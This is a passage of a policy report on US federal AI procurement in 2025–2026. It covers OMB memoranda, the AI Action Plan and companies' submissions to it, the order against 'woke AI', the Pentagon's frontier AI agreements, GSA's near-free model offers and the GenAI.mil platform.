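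M-25-21 required a new compliance plan by September 30, 2025. A list kept by the software reseller Carahsoft shows plans with that date from the State, Treasury, Interior, Agriculture and Commerce departments. It leaves the Pentagon's entry blank, though this does not prove that the department never wrote a plan. The same list dates the Pentagon's AI strategy to January 9, 2026, more than three months after OMB's deadline for large agencies.

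Vought had also required chief AI officers to be senior enough to deal regularly with the deputy secretary. The Pentagon's had reported directly to that official, but in 2025 the department put the office under its research and engineering branch, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Some analysts warned that the move could sideline AI. Andrew Mapes, the office's acting second-in-command, said it was helping the office move faster, though he was unlikely to criticize it in public. The change does not necessarily breach M-25-21, because the officer may still have regular access to the deputy secretary, but it shows how much freedom a department has in applying OMB's requirements.

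### What OMB's rules could do for defense demand

OMB could do little directly to increase the military's demand for frontier models. These memoranda gave it no authority over the systems used for intelligence, command and weapons, and it provided no new money for other systems. M-25-22 also refers throughout to contracts and solicitations but never mentions other transaction agreements, which the Pentagon prefers to use when buying prototypes from technology companies. Officials using such an agreement could reasonably wonder whether the memorandum applied.

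General office software is the main exception. The Pentagon has roughly three million military and civilian personnel, and many of them work on unclassified networks, where a writing or coding assistant would fall under OMB's rules. Most such uses are not high-impact, and a company could sell many licenses for them without working on weapons. Vought told agencies to write a policy on acceptable uses of generative AI within 270 days, by December 29, 2025, which made it harder for them to leave the question unanswered.

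Vought also promoted adoption indirectly, by helping agencies share procurement information. He gave the General Services Administration 100 days to plan public guides to buying AI and 200 days to build an online repository for agencies. The repository could include standard contract clauses and the prices agencies had already negotiated. A Pentagon office that wanted a chatbot could then copy another department's terms instead of spending months working out its own. He also told agencies to seek out companies that had "not previously considered working with the Executive Branch", an aim close to Biden's in NSM-25. Companies would find it easier to sell to agencies, but a discount given to one agency would soon become known to the others.

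The third channel was the administration's message to agencies. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, said in the White House (2025) announcement that agencies had a "widening gap" in adopting AI, and largely blamed unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement. Agencies had more than doubled their recorded uses of AI in the previous year, so he may have meant a gap with private companies. Vought told agencies they "must lean forward" on adoption. Young had also encouraged adoption in M-24-10, but nearly always with a reminder about responsibility. An official who was nervous about buying a chatbot could more easily use her memorandum than Vought's to justify waiting.

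This message probably made little difference at the Pentagon, where officials had been promoting generative AI since 2023 and had already set aside money for frontier pilots. The department, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025, later opened its AI strategy by quoting the sentence on AI dominance from Executive Order 14179 (Department of War, 2026). Trump's statement of ambition was probably more useful to defense officials than OMB's procedures, because they could cite it to support almost any purchase, including those that OMB's rules did not cover.

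## The July 2025 AI Action Plan and what companies had asked for

Trump's advisers published the AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, one day after the deadline he had set in January. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) first asked the public for ideas and accepted comments until March 15. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, put 10,068 of them online. Most of the leading AI companies submitted comments. By then OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all loosened their rules on military or intelligence work, so they were writing as companies that supplied the government or hoped to.

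### What the companies requested

OpenAI (2025) called AI adoption in federal agencies "unacceptably low", especially among national security staff, and blamed slow approvals. Cloud software for federal agencies normally has to pass FedRAMP, a security review that OpenAI said takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for the commercial equivalent. It wanted a faster route for suppliers that met criteria such as being incorporated in the US and having their own model in the top 20 on a recognized benchmark. A start-up that builds on someone else's model would not meet the last criterion, so the proposal would have helped OpenAI against some of its competitors. OpenAI also wanted the government to let agencies try tools on real data during the review, which it thought would give them new services about a year sooner.

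OpenAI also proposed models that no ordinary customer would buy, trained on classified data for jobs such as geospatial intelligence or classified nuclear work. These would probably have to run on computers at secure sites. OpenAI asked the government to fund the projects and secure the computing power immediately. A company also needs a facility clearance, or official approval to handle classified work, and OpenAI complained that getting one can take a year or longer. It asked officials to speed up the process for "frontier AI labs committed to supporting national security".

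Anthropic (2025) made the broadest proposal for adoption. It wanted the administration to find every instance of federal employees processing text, images, audio or video, and to add AI to that work. It also proposed that OMB work with Congress on the obstacles and put "substantial AI acquisitions" in the president's budget, and that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies fully use their existing powers to buy AI faster.

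Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for faster security clearances for people in the industry and for classified computing, but for different reasons. OpenAI wanted them to help it build and sell AI. Anthropic wanted the clearances mainly so that AI companies and intelligence agencies could share warnings about spies and misuse, and the classified computing so that government testers could examine powerful models for dangerous abilities.

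Six weeks after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, Anthropic also urged the White House to keep using NSM-25 and the 2024 framework, citing both by name. It "strongly" advocated a joint working group of the Pentagon and ODNI to recommend changes to the procurement rules. Biden had already ordered officials to set up such a group by November 23, 2024, as the first procurement task in NSM-25. Anthropic may have wanted to protect an existing group, but it wrote as if the group still had to be created, so it may have been largely unaware of a task meant to help companies like it.

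In its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google wanted agencies to accept each other's security approvals instead of repeating them, and not to impose special purchasing requirements on a system just because it contains AI. It also wanted national security agencies to keep using several cloud providers and models, matched to the job. Its section on government adoption did not mention clearances, possibly because Google was already one of the Pentagon's main cloud suppliers.

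Google also recommended "preserving existing risk-management guidelines" on AI in national security, including use restrictions and minimum practices for high-impact AI and AI that affects federal personnel. These are the categories in the 2024 framework. Five weeks earlier, Google had dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. A government rule has some advantages over a company pledge, since it binds competitors equally and managers can cite it when their staff object to military work. Google did not give these reasons, but its request fits with OpenAI's October 2024 statement that the framework could make more national security work possible.

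Meta devoted most of its submission to open models, which anyone can download and adapt. It urged agencies to use them wherever possible and argued that they are more secure, easier to customize and better for national security, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. It warned that export controls on them would let Chinese companies like DeepSeek set the world's standard, as quoted in Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*.

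### What the plan recommended for defense

Trump's advisers wrote a 28-page plan with more than 90 proposed federal actions. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces the text. The section on the Pentagon opens with a call for the United States to "aggressively adopt AI within its Armed Forces" while keeping that use secure and reliable. The section covers both office work and fighting. Other proposals that affect the military and the intelligence agencies appear in other sections.

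In its most far-reaching proposal, the AI Action Plan called for the Pentagon to develop a quick way to classify and evaluate its workflows, the sequences of steps by which it gets a job done, and then list those it most wanted to automate. Once AI could do one successfully, the department "should strive to permanently transition" to the AI version as quickly as practicable. If a model learned to check travel claims as accurately as an office's twenty clerks, for example, the office would move the clerks to other work and stop maintaining the manual process.

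This goes further than NSM-25, in which Biden concentrated on removing obstacles to buying and approving models. It is also more valuable to a supplier, because an office that has given up its manual process cannot easily stop paying for the model. But the advisers did not define success, and a permanent change is hard to reconcile with OMB's April instructions to avoid depending on any one vendor. If the supplier raised its prices or withdrew the model, the office would need a replacement quickly and might no longer have anyone who remembered how to check a claim manually.

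The second new item was an "AI & Autonomous Systems Virtual Proving Ground". A proving ground is where a military tests weapons and equipment. A virtual one would presumably use simulation, but the advisers did not describe it further. They asked the Pentagon to begin by working out the technical, geographic, security and resourcing requirements. They may have wanted some physical test sites as well, since a purely virtual proving ground would not obviously need geographic requirements.

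The AI Action Plan also recommended that the Pentagon sign agreements with cloud companies and other operators of computing infrastructure to get priority access in a national emergency. In a major war, military demand for AI could rise suddenly, when the computers that run commercial models would already be in use by other customers. The agreements could cause problems for AI developers that rent their computing power, because the Pentagon might take capacity they need to serve their other customers, including other government agencies.

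The plan also recommended that the Pentagon and ODNI regularly update assessments of how far the United States, its competitors and its adversaries had adopted AI in their national security establishments, and adjust their own adoption accordingly. Such comparisons could reveal a real gap, but they could also encourage officials to buy tools just to keep up with rivals whose widely deployed AI may not work.

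The AI Action Plan called for the agencies' most sensitive data to be kept in data centers that could resist attacks by "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". It proposed that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and others work with industry to write new technical standards for these centers, and that agencies make more use of classified computing.

The AI Action Plan proposed a mandate that all federal agencies, "to the maximum extent practicable", give every employee whose work could benefit from frontier language models access to them and suitable training. This was broader than anything in NSM-25. Most office workers could benefit from a chatbot in some way, so at the Pentagon this could mean millions of users.

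The AI Action Plan also acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model gives a particular output, which makes it hard to use advanced AI where lives are at stake. It proposes a research program on the problem, led by DARPA. It also calls for ODNI to publish a standard on AI assurance under Intelligence Community Directive 505, the Biden-era directive that incorporated the restrictions of the 2024 framework. None of the plan's three main parts mentions NSM-25, but the proposed standard would build on rules that came out of it.

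All of these appear under the heading "Recommended Policy Actions". The advisers attached no money or dates to the defense items, and they did not say which Pentagon office should do the work. DefenseScoop's *Trump eyes new Pentagon-led ‘proving ground’ in much-anticipated AI action plan* (2025) pointed out that they never named the Chief Digital and AI Office in connection with the new tasks. Biden's NSM-25 was also short of money, but it gave officials 30 deadlines.

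Companies could still treat the plan as a sign of demand. The law firm Skadden told clients in *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) that the plan promised "a wide range of business opportunities" for AI developers, and advised them to study it. In *America's AI Action Plan*, Crossan, Franco and colleagues (2025) also predicted significant opportunities, along with "enhanced expectations" of companies.

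### What officials carried out

Officials made the most visible progress on access to language models. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiated terms that any agency could use. In a statement published by Google Cloud, a senior GSA official described the deal for Google's Gemini models as "delivering on the President's AI Action Plan". In September 2025, GSA announced a similar arrangement for Meta's Llama models, citing both the plan and OMB's April rules (GSA, 2025).

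The prices were close to zero. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed an 18-month contract that September to supply its Grok models at $0.42 per agency, and that OpenAI had a $1 contract that ran until August 2026. By March 2026, the government's shared AI site, USAi, listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft as suppliers.

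The Pentagon had its own platform, GenAI.mil, which included Grok. Hickok wrote that more than 3 million military and civilian personnel accessed it. That is about the size of the whole department, so it is more likely the number allowed to use the platform than the number who did. Even so, access on that scale comes close to what the advisers had proposed for the Pentagon. These arrangements made tools available but did not amount to the plan's mandate, because an agency could decline GSA's terms or buy licenses for only a few staff.

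In September 2025, OSTP acted on another of the plan's recommendations by asking the public which federal regulations hinder the development and use of AI. The plan also recommended changing procurement guidelines so that the government would buy only language models free of "top-down ideological bias". Trump ordered that change on the day of the plan's release, and OMB issued the guidance in December.

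The more military items are harder for outsiders to trace. An assessment of Chinese military AI would normally be classified. Agreements on emergency computing may contain terms that neither side wants to publish, and the Pentagon could "scope" a proving ground in an internal study. The lack of public information about these items is therefore poor evidence that the Pentagon ignored them.

A completed item also does not show that the plan caused it. GSA already had OMB's April instructions to make AI easier to buy, and the Pentagon had been working on generative AI since 2023. The plan gave officials at both agencies a presidential priority to cite, which may have helped them persuade reluctant colleagues, but both agencies would probably have acted without it.

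### How the requests compare with the text

The table sets the companies' main requests on government adoption and national security beside the nearest recommendation in the plan.

| Request | Made by | Nearest recommendation | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools for federal staff generally | Anthropic | Frontier language models for all staff who could benefit | Close |
| Classified computing | OpenAI, Anthropic | Standards for high-security data centers; more classified computing | Close, but no funds |
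| Government testing of models for security risks | OpenAI, Anthropic | Tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in partnership with developers | Close |
| Choice among several models | Google | A GSA "procurement toolbox" with multiple models | Close, though not specific to national security |
| Faster procurement | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | The same toolbox | Partial |
| Open models in agencies | Meta | A "supportive environment" for open models, with measures mainly for researchers and businesses | Partial |
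| Keeping limits on national security uses | Google | More work on the Pentagon's responsible AI guidance | Weak |
| Faster security approval of cloud software | OpenAI, Google | None | None |
| Faster clearances | OpenAI (facilities), Anthropic (people) | None | None |
| Models trained on classified data | OpenAI | None | None |
| A Pentagon and ODNI group on procurement rules | Anthropic | None | None |
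| AI purchases in the president's budget | Anthropic | None | None |

The companies were most successful with their general requests. The Action Plan calls for more government staff to have AI and for secure places to run it. It omits most of the requests that would have cost money or required a specific office to change its procedures, including those on clearances and cloud approvals, which companies saw as the real obstacles. Some of these requests may have been too detailed for a 28-page plan, and officials could still address them separately.

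### Who influenced whom

A senior White House official told reporters on the day of the plan's release that the submissions "ultimately were reflected in the report", according to DefenseScoop. Anthropic said the same day that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own submission.

One of Anthropic's examples is inaccurate. It credited the advisers with giving OMB the job of addressing "resource constraints, procurement limitations, and programmatic obstacles" to federal adoption, but those words come from Anthropic's own March submission. The closest task the plan gives OMB is to work with agencies to remove rules that unnecessarily hinder AI, which doesn't cover resources. Anthropic had reason to stress its agreement with the administration that day, because in the same statement it criticized Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell H20 chips to China and regretted that the plan did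 not do more to make developers disclose their safety testing.

A match between a request and a recommendation is weak evidence of influence. OSTP received more than 100 times as many responses as the plan has recommendations, so almost any sensible recommendation would have matched somebody's submission. Just Security lists think tanks, trade groups and civil society organizations among the respondents, as well as the AI companies. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposed securing American data centers, funding research on AI reliability and building the government's ability to test American and foreign models. The plan has counterparts to all three. If IFP and Anthropic both asked for government testing, we cannot tell from the plan's text which of them persuaded the advisers, or whether the advisers already agreed.

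Some of the ideas also predated the consultation. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has a large role in the plan, was already responsible for voluntary testing under NSM-25, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. Anthropic's submission cited NSM-25, and so partly repeated the government's own policy.

Unusual requests are a better test of company influence, because fewer people would think of them independently. OpenAI's requests for a top-20 benchmark rule and classified models, and Anthropic's budget request, are all fairly distinctive, but the Action Plan adopted none of them. The most likely case of influence is Anthropic's proposal to give, in effect, every government worker an AI assistant. The Action Plan's mandate on access to frontier models is similar in scale and had no obvious precedent in earlier directives, though a White House that wanted faster adoption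 could easily have come up with it on its own.

The defense section also has several items that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not request in their passages on government adoption, such as a virtual proving ground and first claim for the Pentagon on commercial computers in a crisis. Google, as a cloud provider, had some reason not to want the latter. Anthropic wrote about adding AI to existing workflows, but not about making the change permanent. These ideas probably came from the Pentagon or the White House, though drafts of the plan or records of meetings would be far better evidence than a comparison of texts.

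The administration also influenced the companies, which tailored their requests to its known views, so some resemblance between those requests and the plan is to be expected. OpenAI opened its letter by quoting Trump's policy of "global dominance", and Google welcomed the same goal in its first paragraph on the administration. Platformer reported that the word "safety" appears just once in each of their submissions. OpenAI actually used it at least three times, but two of those uses are in a sentence about promoting American companies' interests in standards bodies abroad. Platformer argued more broadly that Anthropic had presented AI risks as matters of national security because the new administration would listen to that.

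In the same letter, OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership in which companies would share information about their models with the government. In return, they would get protection from some state AI laws and "glide paths" to contracts, including national security projects. The proposal shows that OpenAI saw its government business and its regulatory problems as parts of one relationship, but it does not sound like the company was taking on military work reluctantly to please officials.

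The plan came too late to start the companies' move toward defense. All four had changed their policies by February 2025, and the Pentagon had announced awards to leading AI developers earlier in July. The plan may have encouraged them to go further. Meta cited it in September when it extended Llama to more American allies. The near-free contracts with GSA are perhaps better evidence, because a company that charges an agency a dollar clearly has a motive other than immediate revenue. It may expect to charge more once staff depend on the product, or it may value the goodwill of an administration that wants quick adoption. Either would be a response to the government's signals, but the plan was only one of them, and the companies would have wanted such a large customer anyway.

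### The order against "woke AI"

Trump signed three executive orders alongside the plan, as Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) notes. One concerned permits for data centers, and another concerned exports of American AI. The third, Executive Order 14319, set conditions on the language models that agencies may buy.

In the text, published in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), Trump argued that developers had sacrificed accuracy to "diversity, equity, and inclusion", or DEI. He gave the example of a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures of them. He then ordered agency heads to buy only language models that comply with two principles:

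- **Truth-seeking.** The model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** The model must not manipulate its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its outputs, unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

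The exception at the end of the second principle allows a model to write a partisan speech if a user asks for one. A developer may also build in a point of view if it discloses that view, for example by publishing the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything). Trump told OMB to accept this kind of disclosure and, where practicable, to avoid demanding a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

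New contracts had to require the vendor to pay the cost of removing the model if the agency terminated because the vendor had broken the terms and failed to fix the problem in a reasonable time. For a company that charges an agency $1, that cost would be more than it earned from the sale.

Trump gave OMB 120 days to issue guidance and told it to make exceptions "as appropriate" for national security systems. OMB published *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), numbered M-26-04, on December 11, three weeks late. The memo exempted national security systems but encouraged agencies to apply the rules to them as far as practicable. A chatbot on the Pentagon's ordinary office network therefore has to meet the two principles, while a model that helps a commander choose targets does not. In a footnote listing the policies that govern AI in national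 security systems, OMB again left out NSM-25, which was still in force.

OMB softened the order slightly. When it restated the second principle, it dropped the words "such as DEI", so its version prohibits ideological dogmas without naming one. It also relied mainly on documents. Every agency seeking to buy a language model must ask the vendor for four things:

- its acceptable use policy, which sets out appropriate and inappropriate uses of the product
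- a summary "card" describing the model, the system or its data
- guides for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

An agency that wants more assurance can ask about training, system prompts, content filters and the vendor's own tests for political bias, including their results. It can also ask whether the vendor changed the model to comply with a foreign government's rules. OMB treated the acceptable use policy as ordinary paperwork and did not tell agencies to negotiate over what it prohibits.

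The rules applied at once to new solicitations and orders. Agencies had to update their procurement policies by March 11, 2026. They have to add the terms to existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", but should do so before using an option to extend a contract. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB decides otherwise.

Models that agencies acquire under a free, open-source license are exempt from the contract requirements, although OMB expects agencies to check them before use. An agency's lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether this exemption covers Llama. As Platformer noted in another context, the Open Source Initiative does not accept Llama as open source because of the restrictions Meta places on it.

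### Neutral tools or official control of answers

Supporters see the order as a quality standard that any careful customer might set. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser and one of the order's two designers, said suppliers would have to seek accuracy and not sacrifice it "due to ideological bias", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Trump wrote in the order that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market but has a duty not to buy ones that distort the truth. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reported that Vought described the guidance as a way to increase trust in AI.

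This argument has some merit. An analyst who asks a model about the history of a conflict needs an accurate answer, whatever the developer's politics. Disclosure of hidden instructions would help any customer. Companies also remain free to sell whatever they like to everyone else.

Officials decide what counts as ideology. Trump's order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the ideas that make up DEI, but both are also subjects of academic research. Suppose an Army personnel officer asks a model why promotion rates differ between racial groups. A truthful answer might mention evidence that evaluators are biased, along with other explanations and doubts about the evidence. It would probably comply, since the officer asked the question and the answer included these uncertainties. But a developer that had trained its model to mention such evidence could not be sure how an agency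 would see it, so the safest course would be to train the model to say less.

The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) warns that this kind of chilling effect could make developers hesitant to build tools that address racial inequities, health disparities or criminal justice reform. The effect could reach beyond government, because a company that sells the same underlying model to everyone may find it easier to change that model than to maintain a separate federal version. OMB's softer wording and reliance on disclosure reduce the risk somewhat but do not remove it, because an agency can still cancel a contract. Crowell's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) advises vendors to review the new clauses with that danger in mind.

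Hickok, who heads a group that campaigns on AI policy, instead criticized the rules as too weak. She objected that OMB lets vendors test their own models, sets no minimum level of detail for vendors' documents and largely exempts existing contracts. Her main example was Grok. A coalition that included her organization had told OMB that Grok violated the order because it had produced conspiracy theories about "white genocide" in South Africa and repeated Holocaust deniers' talking points. Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, had told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". But Hickok found in March 2026 that the administration had taken no action and was expanding Grok's use, including on GenAI.mil.

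The two criticisms are compatible. If officials enforced the principles consistently, a developer could learn from their decisions what the government would accept. When the standard is vague and officials take no action in a prominent case, the developer has to guess, and may reasonably suspect that its relations with the administration will matter as much as its model's answers. There was no sign by then that an agency had canceled a contract under the order for ideological bias, so the concern was still about how officials might use the power.

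The exemption for national security systems gives defense suppliers only limited protection. A developer that wants both the Pentagon's office business and its classified work has to satisfy the two principles for the office business, and will often offer closely related models for both. It could adjust the office version through its system prompt and leave the underlying model alone. This would be cheaper than retraining, and OMB asks vendors in its guidance to disclose this kind of change.

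## The Pentagon's frontier AI contracts of 2025

The Pentagon signed agreements with four leading AI developers before Trump's advisers published the AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office announced an award to OpenAI on June 16 and awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI on July 14. Each award was reported in headlines as worth $200 million, but the Pentagon had committed only about 1% of that.

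### What the Pentagon signed

The terms appear in two of the Department of War's daily contract notices, *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) and *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025). All four awards are prototype other transaction agreements, flexible contracts exempt from much of procurement law. They are "fixed amount", so the parties agree on a payment in advance and the company normally bears the cost if the work takes longer than it expected. Each company is to develop "prototype frontier AI capabilities" for both "warfighting" and "enterprise" work, where "enterprise" means running the Pentagon as an organization.

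| Company named in the notice | Date of notice | Ceiling | Obligated at signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Public Sector LLC | June 16, 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 |
| Anthropic PBC | July 14, 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 |
| Google Public Sector LLC | July 14, 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 |
| AIQ Phase LLC | July 14, 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 |

The Pentagon's July notice lists an award to AIQ Phase, which is almost certainly xAI's contracting name. The office announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI that day, and the notice lists Anthropic and Google under their own names but does not mention xAI.

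In its July announcement, the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO, 2025) said the companies would help it develop "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas". The office did not specify which ones. An agentic system can take actions as well as produce text. For example, a chatbot can draft a list of the spare parts a truck company needs, while an agent could also check the warehouse's stock and place the order.

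The companies were a little more specific. OpenAI mentioned health care for service members and their families, data on military programs and purchases, and cyber defense, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for 'frontier AI' projects*. OpenAI added that its policies still prohibited using its models to develop or use weapons. Google offered AI agents and access to the chips on which it trains its own models, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms*.

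Much of the early work was deciding what to build. Anthropic described its agreement in a March 2026 lawsuit against the government, reproduced in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*. The company had agreed to "scope and develop use cases" with the Pentagon and eventually to design a prototype service. This was its first direct agreement with the office. Until then, the military had received Claude through contractors such as Palantir.

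### How much money the Pentagon committed

The four contracts have a combined ceiling of $800 million, which is the figure headlines reported. The Pentagon obligated $7,999,992 at signing, about 1 percent of that ceiling.

HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, a page on a website that compiles federal contract data, covers the OpenAI agreement up to March 31, 2026. By then the Pentagon had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised its potential value by one dollar, to $1,999,999. Total obligations were still about $2.0 million. The site's entries for Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase list the same obligation but date from August 2025, so they would not include any money the Pentagon added later.

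The entries also list a potential value of about $2 million, not $200 million. The most likely explanation is that the database counts only the work the two sides have agreed on, and the rest of the ceiling is for projects the Pentagon has not ordered. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) noted that the contracts would total $800 million only if the office exercised all its options.

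Even the full ceiling of one contract would equal only 2% of the $10 billion in annual revenue that OpenAI was bringing in by June 2025. The amount obligated to OpenAI equaled about 0.02% of that revenue.

Breaking Defense's *'OpenAI For Government' launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) contrasted OpenAI's award with the Pentagon's other large technology contracts, which can run for a decade and guarantee only a small part of their headline value. OpenAI's award also guaranteed only a tiny share of its headline value, and although it was originally set to last about a year, an extension has since doubled its length.

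The ratio is extremely low even for military AI. For *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026), Denford, Dawson and Desouza examined federal contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their descriptions. In their latest batch, covering September 2023 to March 2026, agencies had obligated $7.2 billion of a potential $91.8 billion, or about 8%, down from about 15% in the previous batch. Potential values have therefore grown much faster than commitments. The Pentagon accounts for almost 99% of the potential value. The large contractors that now dominate this market are mostly established vendors, so rapid growth in military AI contracts doesn't necessarily mean similar growth for OpenAI or Anthropic.

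Both sides had reasons to like a large ceiling. The Chief Digital and AI Office had important vacancies after the change of administration, and the Pentagon was rumored to be considering cutting it or merging it with another office. Breaking Defense observed that a big award to a famous company helped the office's case for survival. OpenAI used the occasion to launch "OpenAI for Government", combining its existing work for customers such as NASA, the Treasury and the Air Force Research Laboratory. On the day of its award, xAI began offering its products to "every federal government department, agency, or office", according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025).

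The agreements could also lead to much larger production contracts. HigherGov lists all four awards as competed, which is a condition for awarding a production contract without a second competition. An OpenAI spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the project was "structured to lead into a potential follow-on production agreement". A company could reasonably accept $2 million for work that cost it more, because it also gained a chance to become a long-term supplier without bidding again.

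These companies also received defense revenue by other routes. In the March 2026 case, Anthropic's head of public sector told the court that the company stood to lose more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue from existing and expected Pentagon contracts, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales*. Anthropic had an interest in making its losses look large, and the expected contracts may never have materialized. Still, a $2 million obligation could account for very little of that figure, so the July award is a poor measure of what the military was worth to Anthropic by early 2026.

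### How xAI joined the list

The award to xAI attracted the most criticism. xAI's owner, Elon Musk, had led DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting effort, before falling out with Trump. Mathews (2025) wrote in a Fortune headline that Musk "spent months slashing federal contracts" before his company celebrated winning one. Days before the award, xAI's Grok chatbot had produced antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler".

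In September, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about xAI's contract. She asked whether officials had discussed it with Musk while he worked for the government, and how xAI's work differed from that of the other three companies. In *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025), her office cited a former Pentagon contracting official who said that xAI "came out of nowhere" when the department had been considering other companies for months. According to *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags*, an article on her Senate website, Warren had also read reports that the Pentagon did not consider xAI until March 2025.

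The notices describe all the awards in nearly identical words, so they do not answer her second question. Her account is secondhand, and a late entrant can win a fair competition. If the former official was right, the Pentagon was already choosing among the other companies by early 2025, well before the Action Plan and probably before Trump's appointees had much influence on the office's plans. The change of administration may have added a company to an existing list.

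### The General Services Administration's offers

Soon after the Pentagon's awards, the same four companies offered their models to the whole government for almost nothing through OneGov, GSA's program for negotiating one set of terms for all agencies.

| Company | Announced | Product | Price per agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 6, 2025 | ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 for a year |
| Anthropic | August 12, 2025 | Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government | $1 |
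| Google | August 2025 | Gemini for Government | $0.47 |
| xAI | September 25, 2025 | Grok models | $0.42 for 18 months |

GSA called the OpenAI agreement the first of its kind. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the agreement included 60 days of unlimited use of OpenAI's advanced models. Six days later, GSA announced an offer from Anthropic that covered Congress and the courts as well as the executive branch. The agreement with Google added cloud services and AI agents. GSA advertised the last of the four agreements, for Grok, as having the lowest price and longest term so far.

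The 2025 price of $1 per agency is hard to compare with a normal one because it did not depend on the number of users. OpenAI's standard license fee for government users was later $15 per person per month, according to MeriTalk. At that rate, an agency with 10,000 users would pay $1.8 million a year in license fees, compared with $1 under the 2025 offer.

A GSA official told FedScoop in 2026 that the temporary AI offers had saved the government $1.4 billion. That figure gives some idea of the discount. But it probably overstates the benefit if it assumes that agencies would otherwise have bought the same products at the normal price, because many would have bought fewer licenses or none.

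### Why a company would charge a dollar

The companies expected to make their money later. Built In's *Why Are So Many Companies Selling AI Products to the U.S. Government* described the prices as a bid to secure long-term federal contracts. Vendor lock-in would then favor the companies, since an agency that would never have approved a $1.8 million trial may well pay for a tool its staff already use every day.

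OpenAI's next agreement fits this explanation. In September 2026, GSA announced that the company would replace its $1-per-agency offer with charges based on use, at a 50% discount for 27 months from October 1. The new agreement also covers state, local and tribal governments. Even at half price, an agency that uses ChatGPT heavily would pay far more than it did in the first year. OpenAI could not have known these exact terms in 2025, but it presumably did not intend to keep the $1 price indefinitely.

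A nominal price also lets agencies act immediately on an unfunded directive. FedScoop wrote that the barrier to entry had, by design, "all but vanished".

OpenAI's offer made it harder for rivals to charge their usual prices, because agencies would have had to pay them millions for something OpenAI sold for a dollar. Anthropic matched the offer within a week, and Google and xAI went lower. Saving 58 cents would not affect an agency's choice of model, so the last reductions were presumably for publicity.

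The offers cost the companies money, because every answer from a model uses computing power, and they were also risky. As of September 2026, FedScoop reported no plans to renew the offers for Gemini or Claude, which were due to expire that month. According to Anthropic's complaint, GSA had already terminated its agreement with Anthropic in February.

The timing also helped suppliers. GSA announced all four offers before OMB's new protections against lock-in began to apply on September 30, so an agency that accepted an offer did not yet have to plan for switching suppliers later.

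### GenAI.mil

Before the Pentagon built a single platform, it gave its staff access to language models in several ways. The joint commands and the secretary's office could use the Army's Enterprise Large Language Model Workspace, which ran on the commercial product Ask Sage and offered models from several developers. Other staff could use models inside the department's data platforms, including the Maven Smart System.

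On December 9, 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, and Hegseth instructed all 3 million personnel to use it, according to Hunterbrook's *Did The Pentagon-OpenAI Deal Kill BigBear?*. Google's Gemini was the first model on the platform. In February 2026, the Pentagon announced that it would add ChatGPT, and xAI's Grok was reportedly to follow. Anthropic had been negotiating since the fall to put Claude on the platform, but the two sides had not agreed on terms.

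By early February 2026, the platform reportedly had more than 1.1 million unique users, or about 37% of the people whom Hegseth had told to use it. That is fast growth for eight weeks that included Christmas, but a count of unique users doesn't distinguish someone who logged in once from someone who uses the tool all day. Some users may also have been cautious, since the Marine Corps had told its staff in the fall of 2024 to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use", as Breaking Defense reported.

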